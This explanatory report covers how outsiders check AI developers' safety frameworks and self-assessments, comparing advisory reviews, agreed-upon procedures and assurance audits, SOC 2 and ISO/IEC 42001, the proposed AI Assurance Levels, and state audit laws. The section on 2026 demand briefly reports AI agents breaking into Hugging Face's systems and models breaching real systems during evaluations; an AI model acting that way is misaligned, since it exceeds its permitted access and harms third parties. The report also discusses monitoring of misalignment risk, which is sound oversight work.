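# Independent assurance of AI developers' safety frameworks and self-assessments

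## What developers claim about their own safety, and who checks it

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies for keeping those models from causing severe harm, and later publish their own accounts of how well they did so. In independent assurance, outsiders examine those accounts on behalf of people who cannot check for themselves. Accountants do something similar when they examine a company's financial statements for its shareholders, but they can apply settled standards, whereas AI developers have mostly written their own.

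A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its most capable models. A *self-assessment* is the developer's own statement about its compliance with that policy, about its safeguards, or about the risk its models pose.

### What a safety framework contains

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more later made the same promise. By December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares them element by element. The frameworks differ a good deal, but most contain capability thresholds, evaluations, safeguards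 and decision rules.

A capability threshold describes an ability that would call for stronger protection if a model had it. Frameworks most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and "Critical" if, for instance, an expert could use it to develop a highly dangerous new one. Some thresholds are much harder to measure than others, and no single test score can show whether the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has been reached. That threshold is met if models could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible cause.

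Evaluations test how near a model is to a threshold. Researchers typically give the model questions or staged scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR described in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Testers who make little effort to draw out a model's full capability will underrate it, and only seven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared include an intention to draw it out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements, treats a one-time result as a lower bound on capability, because better techniques may later get more out of the same model.

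An auditor would call safeguards *controls*, meaning measures meant to prevent, detect or correct a failure. All twelve frameworks include deployment safeguards, such as access limits or classifiers (separate AI models that screen conversations for dangerous content). Eleven also cover the security of model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied those files could run the model without the developer's filters.

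Decision rules tie the results to an action. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds the acceptable level unless further measures bring that risk down. OpenAI has also treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. In August 2026 it took a similar approach to Astra, an unreleased model whose hacking ability might have reached the Critical level. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements while it continued testing.

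Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk assessment and the plans that follow from it. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it.

An assessor reads a framework for *criteria*, the benchmarks to measure the developer against, but many of the framework's sentences can't be used as criteria. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from outside experts, so it breaks no promise if it seeks none. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. In its earlier policy, Anthropic had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors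 did.

Developers also revise their frameworks. Anthropic put five versions of its framework into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its main framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Before testing anything, an assessor has to establish which version applied on which date.

### The documents that follow from it

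Developers often publish a *system card* when they release a model, a report that includes evaluation results. NPR found that these cards can give little detail on how testers reached those results.

A *risk report* is broader and appears on a schedule. Anthropic promises one every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some that only its staff use. The company sets out the threats it considered, the evidence, the safeguards in place and its judgement of the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also describe notable cases where its practice differed from what it said in the previous report. The report of 14 August 2026 runs to 186 pages, according to the blog ai.rud.is (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The public sees a redacted version, while at least 200 employees receive the full text.

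Developers also publish compliance statements, in which they declare that they kept their own rules or list where they did not. These statements can be very short. In October 2026 Anthropic marked one of its published safety goals as completed, ahead of a January 2027 deadline. The goal was to develop an internal method for finding ways around its weapons filters that would match or beat the outside hackers it pays to do this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* show that the company set the goal, built the system, compared it with its own bounty programme and graded the result. The work may be sound, but outsiders have to rely on the company's own account of it.

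### Three claims that need different evidence

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main safety framework, commits the company to confirming internally and showing externally that its safeguards are sufficient. The evidence needed to support a claim depends on the kind of claim, and developers' documents mix very different kinds.

Developers may claim that they followed their own procedures. An assessor can check this *procedural compliance* using the text of the rule, dated test records and the relevant approvals, without judging whether the model is dangerous. A developer can comply and still be unsafe, or miss a requirement without reducing safety. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under its framework and reported that it had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit. It argued that the delay had produced better evaluations,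 and extended the interval to six months. It also admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, which matters more than the three-day delay. Anthropic itself judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk.

A claim that a safeguard works should be supported by tests of the safeguard and proof that it was running. Anthropic uses classifiers to block help with biological weapons. In August 2026, the company disclosed that these classifiers had been off from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. A setting intended only for Anthropic's staff had disabled both the blocking and the logging. Those platforms handled about 133 million conversations and were used by about 50,000 contractors, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026).

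Auditors distinguish *design effectiveness*, whether a control would work if the company ran it as described, from *operating effectiveness*, whether it did work over the period. A tester who attacked the classifier in a laboratory could have rated it highly and missed this failure. To find it, someone had to ask where the classifier was running and then go back to the raw transcripts, because the logs did not exist. Anthropic searched the affected conversations and found no clear malicious use, but conceded that the discovery made it more likely that there were other problems it did not know about.

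The claim that "the remaining risk is low" is a judgement supported by an argument. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model it had built, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that section with access to some non-public material. It agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used the model, which METR criticised for its small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed largely because of what had emerged since the model's release, including the results of METR's own evaluations, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

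An assessor of such a judgement has to check each step of the reasoning and look for what the developer left out. The case on misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight numbered claims, several of which have subclaims. One is that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and another is that the company has thought of enough ways for things to go wrong. If a claim fails, the assessor must work out how much that weakens the conclusion. Anthropic raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low" between February and August, as ai.rud.is recorded, and reasonable experts could disagree about which of the two ratings the same evidence supports.

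Proving one claim does not establish the next. Anthropic's February report had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk, so a reviewer who confirmed that the company had completed every required step would not have discovered the missing filters.

A related difficulty is that developers write their own thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and since May 2026 it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out that, by Anthropic's own account, its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic said it made the change to track the danger of concern more closely, and that may be right. But an assessor who checks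 only against the current wording cannot tell readers whether the change was wise.

Anthropic has separate external reviews for procedure and reasoning. About once a year, it commissions a third party to check only its main procedural commitments. Another external review covers the reasoning in a risk report. This second review is required only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers models past the automated-research threshold and its public version has significant redactions. Readers therefore can't tell from the phrase "independent review" alone what a company's reviewer examined.

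### Who makes the claim, who checks it and who relies on it

A developer that makes a claim about its own safety also holds most of the evidence and writes most of the criteria for judging it, which is an unusual amount of control for the party being examined. An *independent assessor* is any outside person or body that checks the claim, such as the nonprofit METR or a consulting firm. The assessor's work ranges from private advice to a formal engagement that ends in a conclusion others may rely on, and the confidence it provides varies accordingly.

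The users of a safety claim are the people who act on it. A business customer wants to know whether the product's safeguards will work. Investors care about liability and about safety problems that might delay releases. A regulator looks for breaches of duty, and the board has to decide whether management's judgement of risk is good enough to proceed on. The public bears part of the risk and usually has the least information, since it sees only what the developer or the assessor publishes.

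These users do not all need the same report. A board can read confidential findings about a weak control, but publishing them might help an attacker. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a paper on the website of the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that outside reviews can improve compliance and give assurance to people inside and outside the company. It also notes that reviews carry security risks from sharing information, cost money, and may damage the company's reputation. Other industries have practices that partly reduce these problems.

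In April 2026, Anthropic's Trust gained the right to request an external review of risk reports, but it had not requested one when The Next Web covered the August report.

### Why demand for outside checks rose in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In August OpenAI promised to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra's hacking ability before deployment. In mid-September Anthropic announced that outside evaluators would work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. On 29 September six companies signed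 a voluntary accord at the White House that included working with an external auditor or evaluator.

OpenAI said on 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that it was pacing releases to meet its safety standards. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Kumari reported that month, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, that much of the testing was still done in-house. When a developer ends a pause because it judges that its safeguards have caught up, that judgement will be another self-assessment for outsiders to check.

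### The order of the work

Whoever commissions a check should first decide what kind of engagement it will be, because that determines how much confidence users may place in the result. The commissioner then identifies the legal duty, which may dictate part of the scope, and reviews the company's own checks, since an outsider can build on good ones and will need to do more where they are weak. It makes sense to appoint the assessor and agree on pay, access and publication only after these steps. The assessor first tests the company's procedures, where the records are most likely to provide a clear answer, then tests the safeguards, and judges the overall risk last because that judgement draws on both.

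## Advisory reviews, agreed procedures and assurance audits

A developer can ask an outsider for private advice on its safety claims, a fixed list of tests, or an *assurance engagement*. In an assurance engagement, an independent practitioner gathers evidence, measures a subject against stated criteria and issues a conclusion that others may rely on. The conclusion can carry limited or reasonable assurance. If one firm examined the same approval records under all four arrangements (advice, fixed tests, limited assurance and reasonable assurance), the resulting documents would deserve very different amounts of trust.

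### What an assurance engagement requires

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards that accountants use around the world. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the general standard for work other than audits and reviews of past financial information, and it covers subjects such as sustainability reports and compliance with a law. People who aren't accountants may also use it if they follow ethical and quality-control rules at least as demanding as the accountants' own.

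An assurance engagement needs at least three parties: the practitioner, the responsible party, who answers for what the practitioner examines, and the intended users, whom the practitioner expects to use the report. For a safety framework, the developer is the responsible party, and it usually also measures its own performance and hires the practitioner. The users may come from inside the developer, as when a board wants assurance on what management has told it. But the people responsible for what is being examined can't be the only users, because assurance is meant to raise someone else's confidence.

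The subject of an assurance engagement must be identifiable, and different people must be able to measure it consistently. That test is easy to meet when the subject is whether an officer approved a model before launch, and much harder when it is whether the remaining risk is low, partly because evidence about the future tends to be less objective than evidence about the past. A practitioner may report on one part of a larger subject, but should then consider what the client left out. The IAASB gives the example of a company that seeks assurance only on its successful sustainability programmes when more important ones did worse. A developer could similarly commission assurance on its approval paperwork and leave out its misuse classifiers.

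Criteria must be relevant to the users' decisions, complete, neutral and understandable. They must also be reliable, meaning that different practitioners would reach reasonably consistent results with them. Vague descriptions of expectations don't qualify, so OpenAI's threshold of "meaningful" help to a novice would need a more exact definition before a practitioner could use it. Developers may write their own criteria, as long as they wouldn't mislead users. An engagement is more likely to have a sensible purpose if the users helped choose the criteria, but customers and the public have had little say in what AI companies' frameworks contain.

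Under the standard, criteria or subject matter unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, so a practitioner can't compensate for weak criteria by offering less assurance. If only some of a framework's commitments are precise enough, the practitioner can give assurance on those, and may need to tell readers that the conclusion doesn't cover the rest.

Before accepting the work, the practitioner must also expect to obtain enough evidence of sufficient quality. If the developer's restrictions on access would prevent the practitioner from reaching a conclusion, the practitioner must not accept the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. During the work, the practitioner asks the developer to confirm in writing that it has provided all the relevant information it knows of. Practitioners must remain sceptical, but they may accept documents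 as genuine unless they have reason to doubt them, so ordinary assurance gives only partial protection against forged documents.

The person who signs must be trained in assurance and understand the subject well enough to take responsibility for the conclusion. Few accountants could judge a test of biological-weapons knowledge. The signer may bring in a qualified expert after checking the expert's competence and objectivity, but remains solely responsible for the conclusion. IAASB (2026) has amended the rules on using outside experts, effective 15 December 2026. AI engagements will depend heavily on such experts, so practitioners will need to work from the amended text.

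Finally, the practitioner must put the conclusion in a written report. Its title must identify it as an independent assurance report, and the text must state the criteria, the level of assurance and the standard the practitioner followed. The report must also summarise the work and keep any recommendations clearly separate from the conclusion.

In the United States, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the corresponding rules in its attestation standards. American accountants call reasonable assurance an "examination" and limited assurance a "review". They also class agreed-upon procedures as attestation work, even though the practitioner gives no opinion. The IAASB does not count such procedures as assurance. An American firm can therefore correctly call a list of factual tests an "attestation engagement", and readers may wrongly assume that it includes an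 opinion.

### How the four kinds of work differ

In an *advisory review*, the client and the adviser agree on the scope. The adviser finds facts, defines problems and recommends changes, generally for the client's use alone. However, if a service meets the definition of assurance, IAASB's standard treats it as assurance, whatever the contract calls it.

*Agreed-upon procedures* are specific tests that the practitioner and the client agree on beforehand. The practitioner carries them out and reports the factual results, and readers draw their own conclusions. The governing standard, IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020), also covers non-financial subjects, such as passenger numbers that an airline reports to a regulator or how a lottery generates its draws. Two practitioners who perform the same procedures should get equivalent results. This rules out a test such as "review whether the safeguards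 are reasonable", since people disagree about what is reasonable. The practitioner must also refuse procedures that seem unfit for their purpose, for instance because the client picked them to bias readers' decisions.

In *reasonable assurance*, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and then gives a positive opinion, such as that a statement is fairly presented. The practitioner must evaluate the design of relevant controls over the information and do more than ask staff to confirm that the controls exist. The practitioner must also test whether those controls worked throughout the period if the approach assumes they did, or if other tests can't provide enough evidence. Reasonable assurance is still less than certainty, because practitioners test selectively and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

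In *limited assurance*, the practitioner accepts a higher risk of being wrong and does less work. That may mean asking staff more questions, inspecting fewer items and doing little or no testing of controls. The conclusion is worded negatively, stating that nothing the practitioner found suggests the claim is materially wrong. The report must warn readers that this assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. The level can range from just enough to make a noticeable difference to users' confidence to just below reasonable assurance. Two limited assurance conclusions with identical wording can therefore rest on very different amounts of work, so the summary of the work matters more than it does in a reasonable assurance report.

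| Engagement | Work done | Form of the result | Who may rely on it | What the practitioner answers for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory review | Whatever client and adviser agree | Observations and recommendations | The client | Competent advice under the contract |
| Agreed-upon procedures | Specified tests | Factual findings, including exceptions | The client and other intended users, who draw their own conclusions | Performing the tests as agreed and reporting them accurately |
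| Limited assurance | Often mainly enquiries and analysis, with fewer detailed tests | Negative: nothing found suggests a material error | The intended users | The conclusion, and enough work to make it meaningful |
| Reasonable assurance | Detailed tests, including tests of controls where needed | Positive opinion | The intended users | The opinion, and enough evidence to support it |

The last column is also a rough guide to liability. An adviser usually owes duties only to the client, and the contract often caps damages and bars others from relying on the work. A practitioner who performs agreed-upon procedures may be at fault for misreporting a result, but generally not for leaving out a test the client never ordered. In an assurance engagement, the practitioner chooses the tests and so can be at fault for choosing too few. Whether a customer or investor who relied on the report could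 sue depends on national law, the contract, and often whether the practitioner knew such people would rely on it.

### One claim under each kind of engagement

Suppose a developer's framework requires a safety officer to approve every internal deployment before staff can use the model. The developer states that all 40 of its internal deployments in the past six months were approved beforehand. Its records contain approvals for 39 of them, 38 given before launch and one given three days after. There is no record for the remaining deployment.

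An adviser might write to the developer: "Your launch system lets a team deploy a model with no approval on file, and two teams did so. We recommend that the system block such launches. We have not verified the records you gave us and provide no assurance on them." This is probably the most useful of the four documents to the engineers who have to fix the problem, but a regulator couldn't use it to establish that the other 38 approvals were genuine.

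Under agreed-upon procedures, the practitioner would report: "We obtained management's list of 40 deployments and compared each approval date with the launch date. In 38 cases the approval came first, and in one it came three days after launch. For the remaining deployment, management could not provide a record and told us that the officer had approved it orally." The practitioner wouldn't comment on whether two exceptions are many or whether the explanation is believable.

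IAASB's model report has a very similar case. The practitioner finds that 36 of 37 large contracts went through competitive bidding, and passes on management's explanation that the other one, worth $65,000, was an emergency. In another test, the amounts paid differed from the signed contracts for 26 of the 37, and management attributed every difference to a 1% rise in sales tax. A reader who looked only at the counts would worry more about the 26 differences than about the contract that skipped bidding, which is the more serious exception.

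In the same model, the practitioner gets the list of contracts from management, and none of the procedures tests whether the list is complete. A practitioner who did the same for the 40 deployments would not discover a forty-first that was missing from the list. If users care whether the list is complete, someone has to add a procedure, such as comparing it with the records of the servers that run the AI models.

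With limited assurance, the result depends on whether the practitioner finds the exceptions. A practitioner who picked ten of the 40 deployments at random would have about a 56% chance of missing both exceptions. The report could then properly read: "Based on our procedures and the evidence we obtained, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the developer's statement is materially wrong." In practice, a sensible practitioner would probably check all 40, because there are so few. Once the practitioner suspects a material error, IAASB's standard requires further work until the practitioner can confirm or dismiss the suspicion. If the errors proved material but confined to these two deployments, the conclusion would begin: "Except for the two deployments described above, nothing has come to our attention..."

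For reasonable assurance, the practitioner would check every approval against the launch records, test whether the list was complete and examine how the approval system worked. The opinion might read: "Except for one late approval, and one deployment for which we could not obtain evidence of approval, the developer's statement is, in our opinion, fairly presented in all material respects."

Of the two exceptions, the late approval makes the developer's statement false. The missing record may mean that nobody gave approval, or that someone did and the evidence is gone. The practitioner has to describe both exceptions in the report. If the framework requires written approval, the missing record is itself a breach, even if the alleged oral approval was given.

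### When two exceptions out of 40 matter

An error is *material* if it could reasonably be expected to influence a decision that users base on the claim. The practitioner judges this by what users as a group need to know, so the threshold is the same for limited and reasonable assurance. Practitioners do less work for limited assurance, but they are not allowed to tolerate larger errors.

A practitioner who finds a 95% success rate must still judge whether the exceptions are material. Suppose the late approval concerned a minor update to a model that staff had used safely for months, and an email later showed that the officer had approved the other deployment in time. The practitioner could then judge the remaining error immaterial and give a clean opinion, even though the word "all" is strictly false. But if the unapproved model was the developer's most capable one and had permission to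 run code on company servers, a single exception could change a board member's mind about the whole approval system. IAASB's standard lists other considerations, including whether the error was intentional and whether it affects compliance with the law. It also gives the example of an organisation that complied with nine provisions of a law and broke the tenth, and leaves the practitioner to judge whether the organisation complied overall.

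If there are material errors, the practitioner gives either a *qualified* conclusion, which uses the words "except for", or an *adverse* conclusion that the statement as a whole is wrong. The choice depends on how serious and widespread the errors are. In the example, a qualified conclusion seems right if the two cases are isolated. An adverse conclusion would be better if they showed that any team in a hurry could skip approval, because the claim would then mislead users about the control.

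The developer could also correct its claim before the practitioner signs. If it wrote that 38 of 40 deployments had prior approval, one was approved late and one had no record of approval, the statement would be accurate, and a practitioner could give a clean opinion on it even though the developer was still in breach of its own framework. The standard allows practitioners to word the conclusion to cover either the developer's statement or its conduct, so readers need to check which one it covers.

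### How to find and read a disclaimer

A *disclaimer of assurance* is a statement that the practitioner was not engaged to give an opinion and gives none. The IAASB's standard requires one in every agreed-upon procedures report. The practitioner must add that further procedures might have revealed other matters, and must make no claim about whether the chosen procedures were appropriate. The practitioner may also limit who can use the report.

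In the model reports, this wording comes under the heading "Practitioner's Responsibilities", before the findings. The opening section gives the report's purpose and any restriction on its use. Advisers have no standard layout, so their disclaimers may be in a covering letter, a notice inside the front cover, the scope section or an appendix. Searching for "assurance", "opinion", "rely", "solely" and "verify" will usually find them. A report without a disclaimer isn't necessarily an assurance report. An assurance report should name a standard, state a level of assurance and give a conclusion in one of the required forms. A document that lacks these is better treated as advice or commentary.

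A practitioner issues a *disclaimer of conclusion* when they have accepted an assurance engagement but can't get enough evidence, and the gap is too serious for an "except for" conclusion. If the developer had lost the approval records for most of the 40 deployments, for example, the practitioner might have to decline to conclude. For a user, this is a warning about the developer's records, whereas a disclaimer of assurance only describes the kind of work the client bought.

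Practitioners are supposed to keep terms such as "we certify", "we verify", "audit", "opinion" and "review" out of agreed-upon procedures reports because readers associate them with assurance. This rule doesn't apply to a developer's press office. If the office announces that an accounting firm "verified" the developer's 40 approvals, readers should ask for the firm's own report.

### What outsiders have published so far

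No accounting or consulting firm seems to have published a formal assurance opinion on a frontier safety framework, though private ones may exist, which developers might show to regulators or large customers. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which rates AI companies' safety practices, credits Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits. It also finds that leading companies' updated frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits" and quantitative thresholds. These two gaps are connected, since an auditor needs precise thresholds to audit against.

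Most existing public assessments come from research groups. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. It gives a score, supporting quotations and reasoning for each of 780 judgements. The scores assess what companies commit to do, so a company could score highly for a well-written promise that it then broke. A low score doesn't show a breach either, because the companies never agreed to meet these criteria.

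An advantage of such a study over an assurance report is that readers can look up the quotations and disagree. In an assurance engagement, the evidence is mostly confidential, so users have to trust the practitioner's competence and independence. METR's review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report falls in between, because METR published its reasoning but also drew on non-public material. The review is more like peer review than an accountant's conclusion, and no accounting term describes it well.

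Developers' own descriptions don't make it very clear which type of engagement they mean. On its Transparency Hub (updated July 2026), Anthropic describes its risk reports as "subject to review by independent external parties". An accountant might take "review" to mean limited assurance, while readers from other fields might think of peer review or a consultant's read-through.

### SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

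Technology companies often show customers a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. The AICPA created the scheme for companies that handle other people's data. An accounting firm examines the company's controls against published criteria for security and, if the company wishes, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. In a Type 1 report, the firm gives an opinion on whether the company described its system fairly and designed its controls suitably, as of a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and their results.

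A SOC 2 report provides reasonable assurance, and a Type 2 report is much better evidence than a Type 1. The criteria cover matters such as who can log in to a system and how the company handles changes and incidents. The report is therefore relevant to the security of model weights if the systems storing them are within the scope the company chose. But the criteria don't require the company to withstand a particular kind of attacker, so a clean report is weak evidence that the company could stop a foreign intelligence service. The auditor also doesn't ordinarily test whether a model can help build a weapon, whether a misuse classifier can be fooled, or whether the developer's judgement of risk is sound.

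If the developer in the example had listed prior approval of deployments as a control in its SOC 2 description, a Type 2 auditor who tested all 40 deployments would have reported the late and missing approvals as exceptions. The overall opinion might still be clean, in which case a customer who read only the opinion page would miss the exceptions.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to govern its AI work. To be certified, a company must show an outside certification body that it has, among other things, a process for assessing AI risks, a programme of internal audits and regular management reviews. Certificates typically last three years, with yearly surveillance visits. Each certificate covers only the scope stated on it, and the public usually sees the certificate but not the auditor's findings.

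The standard requires a company to have a process for assessing and treating risk, but lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable. It sets no capability threshold for biological weapons or automated research. Anthropic, which holds the certificate, describes accredited certifications as "independent validation of our risk frameworks". That description is fair if it means that the company has an orderly system for managing AI risks, but the certificate does not show that anyone outside the company has confirmed the thresholds in its safety framework or the conclusions of its risk reports. A certifier could find the management system sound even while a setting kept the weapons classifiers switched off on some platform, as one did on the platforms Anthropic's contractors used.

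### The AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a scale specifically for AI developers. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. The scale's four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) differ in how much auditors must take on trust and how much of the company they examine.

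| Level | Access and reliance on the company | Confidence the audit can support | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly about the properties of a particular system | The peak of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A broader view of risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
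| AAL-3 | The auditor takes fewer assumptions for granted | Covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Deep enough to test the company's honesty | The auditor can rule out materially significant deception | Not yet feasible |

The paper proposes that no audit, at any level, should remain valid indefinitely, because a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks when a developer changes a model or the software around it. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically once its key assumptions no longer held. They would examine slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, return after a new release or a serious incident, and monitor fast-changing systems continuously. An accountant's report handles change more simply by covering a stated date or period, and the accountant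 has no duty to keep testing after signing it.

Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI developers, including METR, and would probably gain from more auditing. The paper includes a note that authorship doesn't imply endorsement of every claim, or endorsement by the authors' employers. The scale is a proposal without the backing of a standard-setter, unlike the IAASB's own terms.

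AAL-1 carries the label "limited assurance", which already has an exact meaning for accountants. Both uses signal that a more thorough examination is possible and that the assessor took more of the company's word for things. But accountants grade an engagement by the risk that the practitioner's conclusion is wrong, which they reduce by doing more work. An AAL depends largely on the assessor's access and the breadth of the assessment. An assessor could run exhaustive tests on one model and still be at AAL-1, because the company supplied the information and nobody examined the rest of the organisation.

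The accountants' rules on access also make it hard to equate AAL-1 with limited assurance. A practitioner giving limited assurance still needs suitable criteria, sufficient evidence for that level and the developer's written confirmation that it has withheld nothing relevant. If the evidence for reasonable assurance turns out to be unobtainable, IAASB's standard expressly forbids switching to limited assurance for that reason. Where an assessor reports at AAL-1 because the developer refused access to key records, an accountant might have to disclaim a conclusion or withdraw. So an AAL-1 audit would be limited assurance in the accountants' sense only if it met those conditions and ended in the required form of conclusion.

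The top levels of the two scales don't match either. A practitioner giving reasonable assurance can accept documents as genuine when there is no sign of forgery, but an AAL-4 auditor would have to rule out serious deception, so a reader who equated the two levels would expect too much of accountants.

### Whether advice is good enough for now

Advisory work has several advantages while AI safety standards are immature. A practitioner can't give either level of assurance against vague criteria, and much of what matters most in a safety framework is vague. An adviser can tell a developer that it has overlooked a threat or that a threshold can't be measured. An auditor who checks only whether the developer followed its framework would have no reason to raise either point. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise", and want auditors to be able to set their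 own measures instead of only validating the ones a company chose. Advice is also quicker to arrange, and staff may speak more freely to someone who won't publish an opinion. Over time, advisers' recommendations could lead developers to make the precise commitments that an assurance practitioner needs.

The main objection is that outsiders will mistake advice for an audit. A developer can announce that a well-known firm has examined its safety framework, keep the report confidential and leave readers to assume that the firm approved. Under the IAASB's standard, a practitioner considering an assurance engagement should ask whether the client wants to attach the practitioner's name to the subject inappropriately. Accountants can include opinions in other work without treating it as assurance only if the opinions are incidental, the report is restricted to named users, those users agree in writing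 that the work isn't assurance, and the accountant doesn't present it as assurance. AI research groups and consultancies that don't follow the accountants' standards have no equivalent duty.

The objection is much stronger against publicizing advisory work than against the advice itself. A developer misleads nobody if it keeps an adviser's report private and does not use the adviser's name publicly. If it wants public credit for the work, it should publish the scope and disclaimer along with the adviser's name, and preferably the findings too.

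A developer can also split the work into separate engagements. IAASB's standard allows a practitioner to perform agreed-upon procedures and make recommendations for the same client, as long as readers can clearly distinguish the two. The developer with 40 deployments could publish the factual findings on its approvals now, since checking dates and records doesn't require a mature science of AI risk. It could also get private advice on whether its safety officer was asking the right questions before approving the deployments.

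## What laws and voluntary accords require

A developer that voluntarily hires an outsider can choose between advice, fixed tests and assurance. From 2028, Illinois's new AI safety law, SB 315, will require large developers to commission an independent audit every year. California's and New York's AI safety laws do not require an audit, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would go further than Illinois by having outside bodies judge whether a developer's safety measures are good enough.

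| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (federal bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enacted; audits start in 2028 | In force | In force from 1 January 2027 | In a House committee in September 2026 |
| Who it covers | Developers of frontier models, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | As in Illinois | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models, with duties that vary with size |
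| What an outsider must check | Compliance with the Act, and internal controls | Nothing | Nothing | Whether safety protocols are adequate |
| Criteria | The Act's duties, including the duty to follow one's own framework | None for an outside check | None for an outside check | "Adequate mitigation" of catastrophic risk |
| Who checks | An independent third party that meets rules on competence and conflicts of interest | No outside assessor; state officials receive the developer's reports | No outside assessor; state officials receive the developer's reports | A licensed verification organisation |
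| Level of assurance | An "audit", which could mean more than one level | None | None | A finding that the protocols are adequate |
| What becomes public | Framework, transparency reports and audit report | Framework and transparency reports | Framework and transparency reports | The developer's reports on its models |
| If something fails | The attorney general can enforce; private parties can't sue under the Act | The attorney general can seek civil penalties | Private parties can't sue under the Act | The government can revoke a verifier's licence |

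### Illinois and the first compulsory audit

The Illinois audit applies to "large frontier developers", companies that train the most capable models and had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the three state laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, in effect every major developer in the world. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

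Law firms describe the scope of the audit slightly differently. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor examines compliance with the Act's obligations and assesses the company's internal controls for compliance. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes an audit of compliance with the Act's framework requirements, which sounds narrower. The Act also requires developers to send assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical safety incidents to the state, and to run an anonymous reporting channel for staff. An auditor who took the narrower view might not check whether the company had reported incidents as required. The auditor will need to determine the scope from the wording of the statute and state it in the report.

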